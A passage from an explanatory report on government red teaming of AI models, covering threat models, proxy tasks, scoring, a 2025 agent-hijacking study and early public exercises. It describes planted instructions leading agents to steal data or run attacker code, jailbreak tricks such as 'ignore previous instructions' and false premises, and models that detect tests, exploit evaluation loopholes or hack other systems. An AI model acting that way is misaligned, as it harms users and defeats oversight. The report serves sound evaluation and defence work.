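# Government red teaming of AI models for risks the government knows little about

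## What is government red teaming, and what does it mean to know little about a risk?

In government red teaming of AI models, experts working for a state act as attackers or misusers and try to get a dangerous result from a model, before or after its developer releases it. These agencies look mostly for a few severe harms: help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; computer break-ins; and actions by the model that nobody asked for. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

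The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Companies borrowed it for staff who try to hack their own employer to find weak points before attackers do. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) described a broader meaning in AI, which covers any program where users try prompts to see which ones produce bad outputs.

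The best-known official definition dates from the same month, October 2023, when the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Such tests would commonly take place under controlled conditions, with the developer's help. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would usually run them, and the flaws could be anything from discriminatory output to unforeseen behaviour or a risk of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition went well beyond security and that a test could count without any simulated attack. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. However, the definition's first sentence still appears in *artificial intelligence red-teaming*,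 a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the US standards agency). A narrower definition better fits what security agencies do: a structured attempt to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system by acting as an adversary or a misuser would.

### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose a government worries that criminals could use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. In red teaming, a tester plays the criminal, asking the model for help and rephrasing when it refuses, until something works or time runs out. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, which is any organised measurement of a model's abilities or behaviour. Another kind is a benchmark, which gives every model the same fixed tasks, such as two hundred questions on network security with an answer key, and produces a score that is easy to compare across models. Red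 teaming produces messier results, but the tester can follow up on unexpected answers.

A threat model is a written account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI model. For the hospital, it might describe three people with modest programming skills who buy a stolen password, move from the reception desk's computer to the patient records, and encrypt the backups. They need the AI model's help to move across the network, because none of them knows how.

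Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. For example, a separate program might read every request and block those asking for ransomware.

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do. It can be weak, such as asking one plain question, or strong, such as a week of testing in which the model gets a command line, a practice network, many attempts at each task and perhaps further training on hacking exercises. The same model can look harmless under weak elicitation and alarming under strong elicitation.

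Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. Suppose 4 of 20 novices break into a practice network using a search engine, and 9 of another 20 succeed using the search engine and the model. The uplift is 25 percentage points. The comparison group is especially important because a model that recites correct facts the novices would have found anyway gives no uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines an uplift study by its comparison with a baseline, such as internet access without AI.

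Finally, a test target is what the testers want to find out, together with the result that would change a decision. In the hospital example, they want to find out whether the model can get from a stolen password to the backups on a simulated network without human help, and the release would be held back if it succeeds in more than one run in ten. One in ten is the threshold, the level of a measured quantity at which someone treats the model as dangerous enough to require action. Without a threshold, the exercise will still produce interesting observations, but nobody has to act on them.

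### Capability testing and safeguard testing

Capability testing and safeguard testing are easy to confuse. Capability testing measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, while safeguard testing measures how hard those safeguards are to defeat.

If a finished product refuses a hundred questions about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether the model lacks useful knowledge or has a great deal of it behind safeguards that nobody has broken yet. The difference matters because a model without the knowledge needs no safeguards, while those on a knowledgeable model must hold against every determined user for as long as it is in service. Safeguards can also be removed entirely. Anyone can download the learned parameters of an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors can retrain such a model to remove its protections and that developers can't reverse the release.

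Bypassing a model's safeguards does not prove that the model is dangerous. A tester who gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse has learned that its refusals can be bypassed, but the answer may be wrong or may be in any undergraduate textbook.

Weak safeguards matter less if the model scores low on the capability test. If it scores high, or if the testers cannot tell how capable it is, the decision depends on the safeguards. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

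The 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were making it easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. Because the definition covered what a model was capable of, a model still met it if it had technical safeguards against those uses.

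Testing a model's capabilities properly requires a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers never see. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that the law should require companies to give this version to safety-focused government agencies, so that the agencies can check company claims for themselves. Sharing it increases the risk of theft, because a model without safeguards is what a thief would want, and each additional team with access is another place to steal it from. The paper proposes strict security protocols and confidentiality agreements, which is reasonable, but security then depends on how good the protocols are. Government testers who get only the version with safeguards can still test the safeguards, but their findings about capability are a lower limit on what the model can do.

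### Three kinds of ignorance

People who say they know little about an AI risk may mean different things. They may not understand the harm well enough to list the steps that lead from a bad intention or instruction to the damage. They may know the steps but not whether the model can carry them out or teach them. Or they may not know how the model would be used, including who would use it, with what skills and equipment, and for which part of the task.

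Red teaming mostly reduces ignorance about the model. It can also uncover unexpected ways a harm might happen, but it will not show how many people want to release a pathogen, which is a matter for police and intelligence agencies. What the government learns about models also goes out of date as they change. The 2023 order had the Energy Department plan tools for testing whether AI outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats, and required the tools to handle "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning models that did not exist yet.

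Four risks come out very differently on these scales. The placings are rough, and a specialist could move most of them by a notch.

| Risk | How the harm happens | What the model can do | Who would use it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear misuse | Well known to nuclear-armed states, and secret | Unknown until people with the secret knowledge test it | Partly known |
| Computer intrusion | Well known, much of it in public | Partly known, changing fast | Partly known, from real attacks |
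| Biological misuse | Partly known | Partly known | Little known |
| An agent acting outside its instructions | Little known | Little known | Little known, and there may be no misuser |

Governments know some parts of the nuclear misuse risk much better than others. A state with nuclear weapons has understood for decades how they work and what a would-be builder has to get right. But when capable chatbots appeared, it could not know whether they had learned any of this or could derive it. The developers could not tell either, because although they could read every answer their model gave, they lacked the knowledge to say which answers were dangerous. Something is known about potential users, since the material for a bomb is so hard to obtain that few actors could plausibly build one. It is harder to narrow down who might only want advice on smuggling or on a crude radiological device.

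Computer intrusion is the risk that testers understand best. Security professionals have long broken into systems with the owner's permission, the exercise can run on a practice network, and it is easy to tell whether an attack succeeded. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations. Even so, a model that finds new zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, opens routes of attack that no existing threat model lists.

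For biological misuse, the uncertainty begins with the intermediate steps. The 2023 order covered non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a weapon, and each of these is a separate task. A model might help a novice with one but not the next, and its written answers are poor evidence of what someone could then do in a laboratory. The companies that could not rule out meaningful help in 2025 had tested their models and knew something about them, but not enough to settle the question. We can mostly only guess who the novice would be and how far they would get before asking for help.

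The last row concerns AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions such as creating files or working on the web, with little or no human oversight. The government knows little in every column of this row. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition describes the outcome but not how it would come about. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use. The user who gave the instruction may have wanted something entirely innocent. There is still some evidence for the risk. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, from October 2026, mentions reports by OpenAI and Anthropic,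 two leading developers, that their own agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

### Known knowns and unknown unknowns

A more familiar scheme, often called the Rumsfeld matrix after the US defence secretary who made the phrasing famous in 2002, sorts risks into known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 210 published AI safety benchmarks. The paper defines the four categories by two yes-or-no properties, awareness and understanding. Awareness is whether people are conscious of the risk, and understanding is whether they have empirical knowledge of it or verified failures.

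| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Example | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | Toxic language, tested with a fixed set of prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | New jailbreaks, that is, prompts that get round safeguards | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Worse performance on data unlike the training data, which other fields study and safety tests overlook | 5 (2%) |
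| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Herd behaviour that appears only when several models interact | 2 (1%) |

"Unknown knowns" are things that people elsewhere already know, often in a neighbouring discipline, but that the people writing the tests have not learned.

Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative, but an imbalance of 170 to 2 would remain even if many benchmarks were miscoded. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues by keyword and read the papers in batches until further batches showed them no new patterns. This happened at about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. They divided the coding among themselves, and a second author checked each assignment.

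The 81% is better read as a limit of benchmarks than as a verdict on government testing. The search required the word "benchmark", so it would rarely have found one-off exercises in which experts probe a model behind closed doors. The paper's definition of safety also included bias, privacy and fairness, where many failures are already known. Benchmarks also tend to suit known risks better. Of the 210, 186 used fixed data settled in advance, and it is hard to write an answer key for something that nobody understands. A government worried about a poorly understood danger will therefore find few existing benchmarks for it.

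If anything, the figure of 33 makes the field look better than it is. The paper counts GPTFuzz and WildTeaming among the known unknowns, but these methods search for new jailbreaks, which are new ways to get outputs that everyone already recognises as bad. An agent that departs from its instructions for reasons nobody can reconstruct is much less well understood, yet it would fall into the same category.

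The scheme has another difficulty when governments are involved, because it assumes that everyone shares the same knowledge. Knowledge about nuclear misuse is split. How a weapon works is a known known to a weapons laboratory but a known unknown to an AI company, whose staff realise that the danger exists but cannot judge it. The company may not even think to look for some warning signs in a model's answers that a cleared specialist would spot at once. For the company, those signs are unknown knowns, but they are documented in classified files, so its staff cannot learn about them by reading more widely.

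### Who tests, and why a government does it

Four bodies matter most in this report. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, takes part in government testing through an interagency taskforce. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, contributed its weapons knowledge to the first US tests of AI models for nuclear risk. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models.

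CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it got its present name in autumn 2026, after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's focus as "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples don't include nuclear weapons or AI agents acting on their own.

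The taskforce is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it started in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members were to work together to develop evaluation methods and run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

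Secret knowledge is the most solid reason for a state to do this work, even though developers know their models better and pay better salaries. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Their point is about protecting models from theft, but it applies at least as well to testing, because a company cannot check its model against an attack method or weapon design it has never seen.

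Legal authority is nearly as important. US law restricts design information about nuclear weapons to people with a clearance, so a company cannot simply hire a physicist to write the test. Private researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to the literature that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews. A government agency faces less of this risk, but its authority is still limited because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary.

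Independence also matters, because a developer that evaluates its own model has a financial stake in the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a growing literature according to which evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it without depending on the developer. The paper then shows how far practice falls short of this. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and access to only a model's inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits.

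*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) concludes that a public body should take part directly in audits that concern critical risks such as national security, need deeper access than an ordinary user has, and involve sensitive information. It loosely compares this arrangement to auditing in aviation and nuclear energy. The paper concedes that expertise is a weakness, since the public body must know enough about advanced AI to run intensive tests tailored to one model. As one remedy, it suggests a mixed team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. Such a team would probably produce better tests, but much of the case for a government tester was that the company would not be involved.

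## Why is a poorly understood risk hard to test for?

A government with a testing team and access to a model still has to decide the scope of the exercise, who the testers are, how much access they get, what tasks they attempt, how to score the results and when to stop. The hospital break-in was easy to turn into a test because its threat model already determined most of these choices. Without a threat model, the team has to guess, and a bad guess about scope also leads to the wrong testers and tasks.

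### Scope, testers and access

To set the scope of a test, a team needs at least a rough idea of who could cause the harm and how. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing with a hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), goes further and recommends listing full threat models, which it calls threat profiles, before training begins. A team could fill in only part of a threat profile for biological misuse, and even less of one for an agent acting outside its instructions.

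A team without a usable threat model can keep the scope wide and hope that the testers explore. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six early exercises, five of them by AI companies, and found that broad goals such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. The organisers hoped for variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to one type of risk because bad outputs were easy to get there. A team can instead guess at a narrow scope, but it may then miss the danger altogether. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) reports that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

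Choosing testers requires knowing which expertise matters. A government worried about an engineered outbreak will probably recruit virologists. But if novices mostly fail at practical laboratory work, someone who trains beginners may be better than a leading scientist at spotting useful help from a model. The choice also affects which risks testers examine. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on attacks that worked quickly. Subject-matter experts worked for longer, in two cases for six or seven months, and explored different risks in more detail.

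The access testers need depends on how the harm would happen. A chat window may be enough if the danger is bad advice, but if the danger is an agent running programs for days, testers need the tools, computing power and time to run one. A team that doesn't know which danger to expect may test the model thoroughly as a chatbot and learn almost nothing about how it acts as an agent.

A capability test needs a version of the model without safeguards, but even that version can give misleading results. Ahmad and colleagues point out that very early versions, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions well, are harder to use and generally don't show everything the model can do. A team could therefore test the version with the fewest safeguards and still underestimate what the product can do.

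### Tasks that stand in for the harm

Testers can't responsibly ask a volunteer to make a pathogen or let an agent attack a working power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper stand-ins for the harmful task. They might set written questions about laboratory problems, ask novices to work with a harmless organism, or have an agent break into a practice network.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. Four more things have to be true before that score means that the model would help a novice make a weapon:

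- The questions resemble the problems a novice would actually run into.
- The novice can tell a good answer from a bad one and act on it.
- Those problems are what stops novices now.
- Nothing later in the process would stop them anyway.

Testers can study the second point by watching novices do harmless work. To study the others, they need to know the path to harm. If nobody knows it, a score of 90% might be alarming or irrelevant, and more questions of the same type won't show which.

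The U.S. AI Safety Institute sensibly recommends that a proxy task used to test safeguards be at least as easy as the real harm. If a well-resourced team fails at the proxy task, it probably couldn't cause the real harm either. If the team succeeds, the real harm may still be too difficult, so the rule leads to some false alarms in order to avoid false reassurance. However, applying the rule requires judging how difficult the two tasks are relative to each other. A security specialist can do that for a practice network and a hospital's network, but nobody can do it with much confidence for an AI system escaping human control, because there is no real case to compare with.

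Proxy tests can understate or overstate a risk. The same guidance warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence about another that looks related, and that cheap early tests may suggest dangerous abilities that more realistic tests don't confirm. UK AISI wants clear evidence and expert advice on whether a proxy is appropriate. It treats automated tests as signposts whose results should correlate with expert red teaming and uplift studies. These checks help, but an uplift study is usually a proxy as well. Two proxies that agree may both leave out the step that matters, and testers need a credible account of the harm to notice the omission. UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot translate evaluation results into assessments of risk without detailed and rigorous risk modelling.

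### Scoring and the drift towards easy targets

Scoring a test requires a definition of success and a judge that can apply it. Both are simple in a capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer and a program can check the answer. For open-ended questions, UK AISI has experts write marking guides, has a language model apply them, and calibrates the model's scores against human scores. This method, like a benchmark's answer key, works only for dangers that somebody understands. Ahmad and colleagues add that as models become more capable, the people judging their answers need more knowledge to recognise a risk.

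*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores can be badly wrong even for familiar risks. It examines the attack success rate, which is commonly the share of harmful goals that testers got a model to fulfil. One earlier study had reported high rates for political requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of its ten test requests clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. Vague risk categories caused a similar problem in one of NIST's first public exercises.

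A fallible judge can also make models appear to differ when they don't. In an example from the paper, two models each give a truly harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it makes different mistakes on each model, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting this requires a sample of responses with known true labels, which may not exist for a poorly understood risk.

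Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that only try to show that a bad behaviour is possible. One confirmed case is enough to show this, whatever the success rate. Red teaming is therefore more useful than a benchmark for unfamiliar dangers, but someone still has to recognise the behaviour when it appears.

These difficulties push testers towards what is easy to score. A tester can make a model produce an insult and have a finding within minutes, but a week spent on an unclear route to a biological weapon may yield only a few pages of doubtful notes, which the organisers will struggle to compare with anything. Automated scores are also easy to produce again for the next model. Published research shows the same tendency. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and placed only two in a group whose methods left the harm undefined at the start and treated defining it as part of the work.

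### When to stop

To decide when to stop, testers need an idea of how many routes to harm remain untried and how hard a real attacker would work. The number of attempts alone can change whether a test finds a successful attack. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

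Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method could draw on 392 responses for each goal, while the rival's score was based on only one, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

A government has the same problem when it sets a testing budget. UK AISI notes that expert red teams usually test each scenario only once, because the work takes so much effort. They would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and the effort an attacker could make, but the size of that gap depends on who the attacker is.

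In practice the release date often decides. UK AISI's pilot approach spends the available time in three tiers:

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | 1 to 2 weeks, including reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

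Worrying or surprising results in one tier of testing trigger the next, more intensive tier. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, but it is awkward for unfamiliar risks because the most intensive search happens only after a simpler test has found something, and someone had to know what to put in that test. UK AISI lists the danger of false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question.

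### The 2025 agent-hijacking study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 government study by CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), measured how much a test can miss when it relies on attacks that testers already know. Agent hijacking happens when someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a website, and the agent follows them instead of doing only what its user asked.

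The institute used AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The framework simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters material that contains a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agents ran on the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which had been among the best models at resisting such attacks in AgentDojo tests.

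The staff first spent several days fixing faults in the framework and adding malicious tasks. The new tasks covered running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails, and the agent frequently carried them out.

Red teamers from the US institute and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They worked on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting and measured the results on tasks they had held back, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the practice examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in the framework. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

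The institute separately examined five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt each and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. These figures come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 11% and 81%. If every case had an independent 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost always produce at least one success, and the average would be close to 100%. Since it reached only 80%, some cases must have remained very hard to hijack while others were easy. The average doesn't show this variation or how serious each task is. CAISI points out that large-scale data theft deserves attention even at a low success rate.

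A test built from known attacks can therefore understate a risk, in this case by a factor of more than seven. Anyone who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the agent fairly safe. The upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did, but that was a poor guide to how well it would resist attacks designed for it.

The study covers one model that is now old and one simulated test environment, so the factor of seven may not hold for other tests. Other models do share the general weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition in which participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 frontier models.

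Agent hijacking is also fairly easy to test for. The testers had a list of older attacks to start from and could check whether the agent had completed the malicious task. For biological misuse or loss of control, they may have neither a similar list nor a way to check the outcome, so a gap of the same size could go unnoticed.

### Two critiques and a reply

Feffer and colleagues argued early on that red teaming lacks an agreed purpose and any standard for reporting. All six exercises they examined found problems, but only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. It was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems properly. Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They proposed a list of questions for organisers, including what they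 are looking for, what level of risk they would accept, whether the testers' resources match an adversary's, and who is responsible for fixes.

The paper covers exercises from the first years of AI red teaming and relies on what companies had made public. Feffer and colleagues also concede that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

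Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions and has shrunk to a search for flaws in models. They want it to cover the whole life of an AI system, from the decision to build it, through data, design and deployment, to its retirement. Some failures arise only when models, tools and people interact, so testing the model alone will not find them. They acknowledge that their proposal needs organisational changes and better tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI.

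Defenders of narrow tests can reply that other people can repeat them and that they lead to fixes. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* includes the extended hijacking test as public software that anyone can run on another model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned red teamers' prompts into automated tests for its image generator DALL-E 3. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, OpenAI built safeguards and new tests for that behaviour. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AI companies work with UK AISI to strengthen safeguards using its findings, though this is the government's description of its own programme. A 2026 Federal Register notice on the security of AI agents also cites the hijacking research.

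Feffer and colleagues are right about reporting. The hijacking study is persuasive largely because it names the model, separates the practice tasks from the final ones and comes with public code. The organisers of a classified exercise can't publish all of that, but they can record it for officials with clearance. When a risk is poorly understood, they won't be able to answer some of the proposed questions, such as what level of risk is acceptable. Writing "unknown" as the answer at least warns whoever reads the result.

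The case for looking at the whole system is strongest for agents. A hijacked agent that can only read a calendar does far less damage than one that can run programs, because of the permissions around the model. The hijacking study partly meets the objection because it tested an agent with tools, although in a simulation. For nuclear misuse, testing the model alone makes more sense at the start, because a weapons laboratory wants to know whether the model has dangerous knowledge, and reviewing the developer's plans for retiring the model won't help with that.

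The reply about repeatability is right about known failures, because rerunning a fixed test after every update shows whether an old weakness has returned. But the 11% also came from attacks that anyone could repeat. Testers who rerun a fixed test should also give fresh attackers time with each new model, and report the two results separately.

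## What did the first public exercises find?

Between August 2023 and December 2024, government bodies in the United States and Singapore helped run four red-teaming exercises with volunteers and outside experts as testers. Most of the harms they tested for, such as false facts, stereotypes and leaked personal data, were milder than those that worry security agencies. But the organisers faced the same choices of testers, tasks and scores as those agencies do, and they made most of those choices in public. Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, helped organise all four exercises, so they share some methods and weaknesses.

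### The DEF CON contest

The August 2023 contest took place at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House announced it three months ahead, and the White House science office helped design it. Mislove (2023) wrote for that office, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the aim was to understand the models' risks by trying to make the models fail. The organisers based the tasks on two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

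Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried eight language models. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement, lists the models' makers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and submitted their attempts for judging. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) gives these results:

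| What contestants tried to get | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or control of a fictitious firm's network | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Praise for a minority group but not for a majority group | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

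These percentages cover only the 2,702 submissions, not all of the more than 17,000 conversations the organisers collected, so they do not show how often the models failed. According to the organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of safeguards. The data did not show which company's model produced each output, so nobody could tell how much the weakly protected models had raised the totals.

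The most useful finding was that asking a question with a false assumption in it worked much better than telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick that failed in all 580 tries. One contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest producer of iron, and the chatbot explained the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. The Washington Post reports that the chatbots mostly resisted role play, while the organisers' summary lists it among the successful strategies. The likely explanation is that the famous role-play prompts failed and looser requests for a story worked.

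An ordinary user can put a false assumption in a question without meaning any harm, so a threat model that starts with an attacker would not have covered this case.

Mislove wrote that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way of identifying novel AI risks. He wrote this in the month of the event, while the organisers were still analysing the results, and what they later published supports a narrower claim. Contestants worked from a list of harms the organisers already knew about. The event improved understanding of how those harms come about, which is useful but different from finding new ones.

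The organisers published their report in April 2024 and made the conversations available to other researchers. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next DEF CON event as less flashy and more procedural, with a setting closer to a real evaluation and less emphasis on one-off prompts.

### NIST starts with spoilers, recipes and travel plans

In September and October 2024, NIST piloted Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that studies what happens when people use AI in controlled but realistic conditions. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online red-teaming part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and attacked three language models in three scenarios. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts or propose nonsensical trips, and a film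 and TV guide reveal spoilers.

The count is different in NIST's own report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which lists seven applications from five organisations for the pilot as a whole. Several applications can run on one model, which might explain the difference, but this explanation appears in neither account.

It may seem odd for a national standards institute to begin with television endings. The instructions to red teamers, which NIST (2025) printed in full, explain that each scenario stands in for something more serious:

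- TV spoilers stand in for information that a system should withhold, including private, proprietary and dangerous information.
- Meal planning stands in for the risks of a system that adapts to its user, such as harmful bias.
- Travel planning stands in for false statements made with confidence.

The lead of NIST's ARIA programme told AFCEA, a US defence technology association, that the underlying risks came from NIST AI 600-1, the institute's list of risks from generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). NIST designed ARIA as a research programme, not for oversight or certification.

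Low stakes have practical advantages. A leaked spoiler hurts nobody, so NIST could open the exercise to strangers and publish its materials. Testers could also recognise failures easily. Anyone can tell that a person with a nut allergy shouldn't be given a recipe with peanuts, or that nobody can drive from San Diego to Honolulu, but very few people could tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work. And if the scoring was faulty, NIST would learn this before a serious decision depended on it.

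Models may also behave differently in these scenarios than in the dangerous situations they represent, which is a common problem with proxy tasks. Developers work hard to train models to refuse questions about weapons, but they have little reason to train them not to reveal how a TV series ends. The pilot is therefore better evidence about NIST's methods than about the real dangers.

Scoring was hard even for these topics. A system broke the rules if it released something forbidden or held back something permitted, so it could not pass by refusing everything. Across the whole pilot, annotators gave 741 initial answers on whether a system had broken a rule in a conversation. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15%). If trained annotators are unsure this often about recipes and TV plots, they would presumably be unsure more often about a danger that nobody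 has defined.

NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' questionnaire answers and gave example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Besides red teaming, it used fixed prompts and "field testing", in which people used the applications normally.

| Type of test | Travel planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
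| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column is a different application doing a different task, so the columns can't be compared. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, says the researchers presented the results this way to keep anyone from ranking the models, since the scores did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The worst score came from red teamers for the travel planner, from ordinary users for the TV guide, and from eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the meal planner. Some of these differences may be noise, but a government that relied on red teaming alone would have scored the meal planner at 3.39 instead of 6.30.

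The red teamers' questionnaire included a question about whether they had produced harmful results outside the original scenario and, if so, what kind. A NIST official said in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". The question is worth copying because it gives testers a place to report such effects.

NIST published its report on the pilot in November 2025. NIST's list of publications also includes a planning manual for similar evaluations, dated September 2026.

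### CAMLIS tests the models and the risk list

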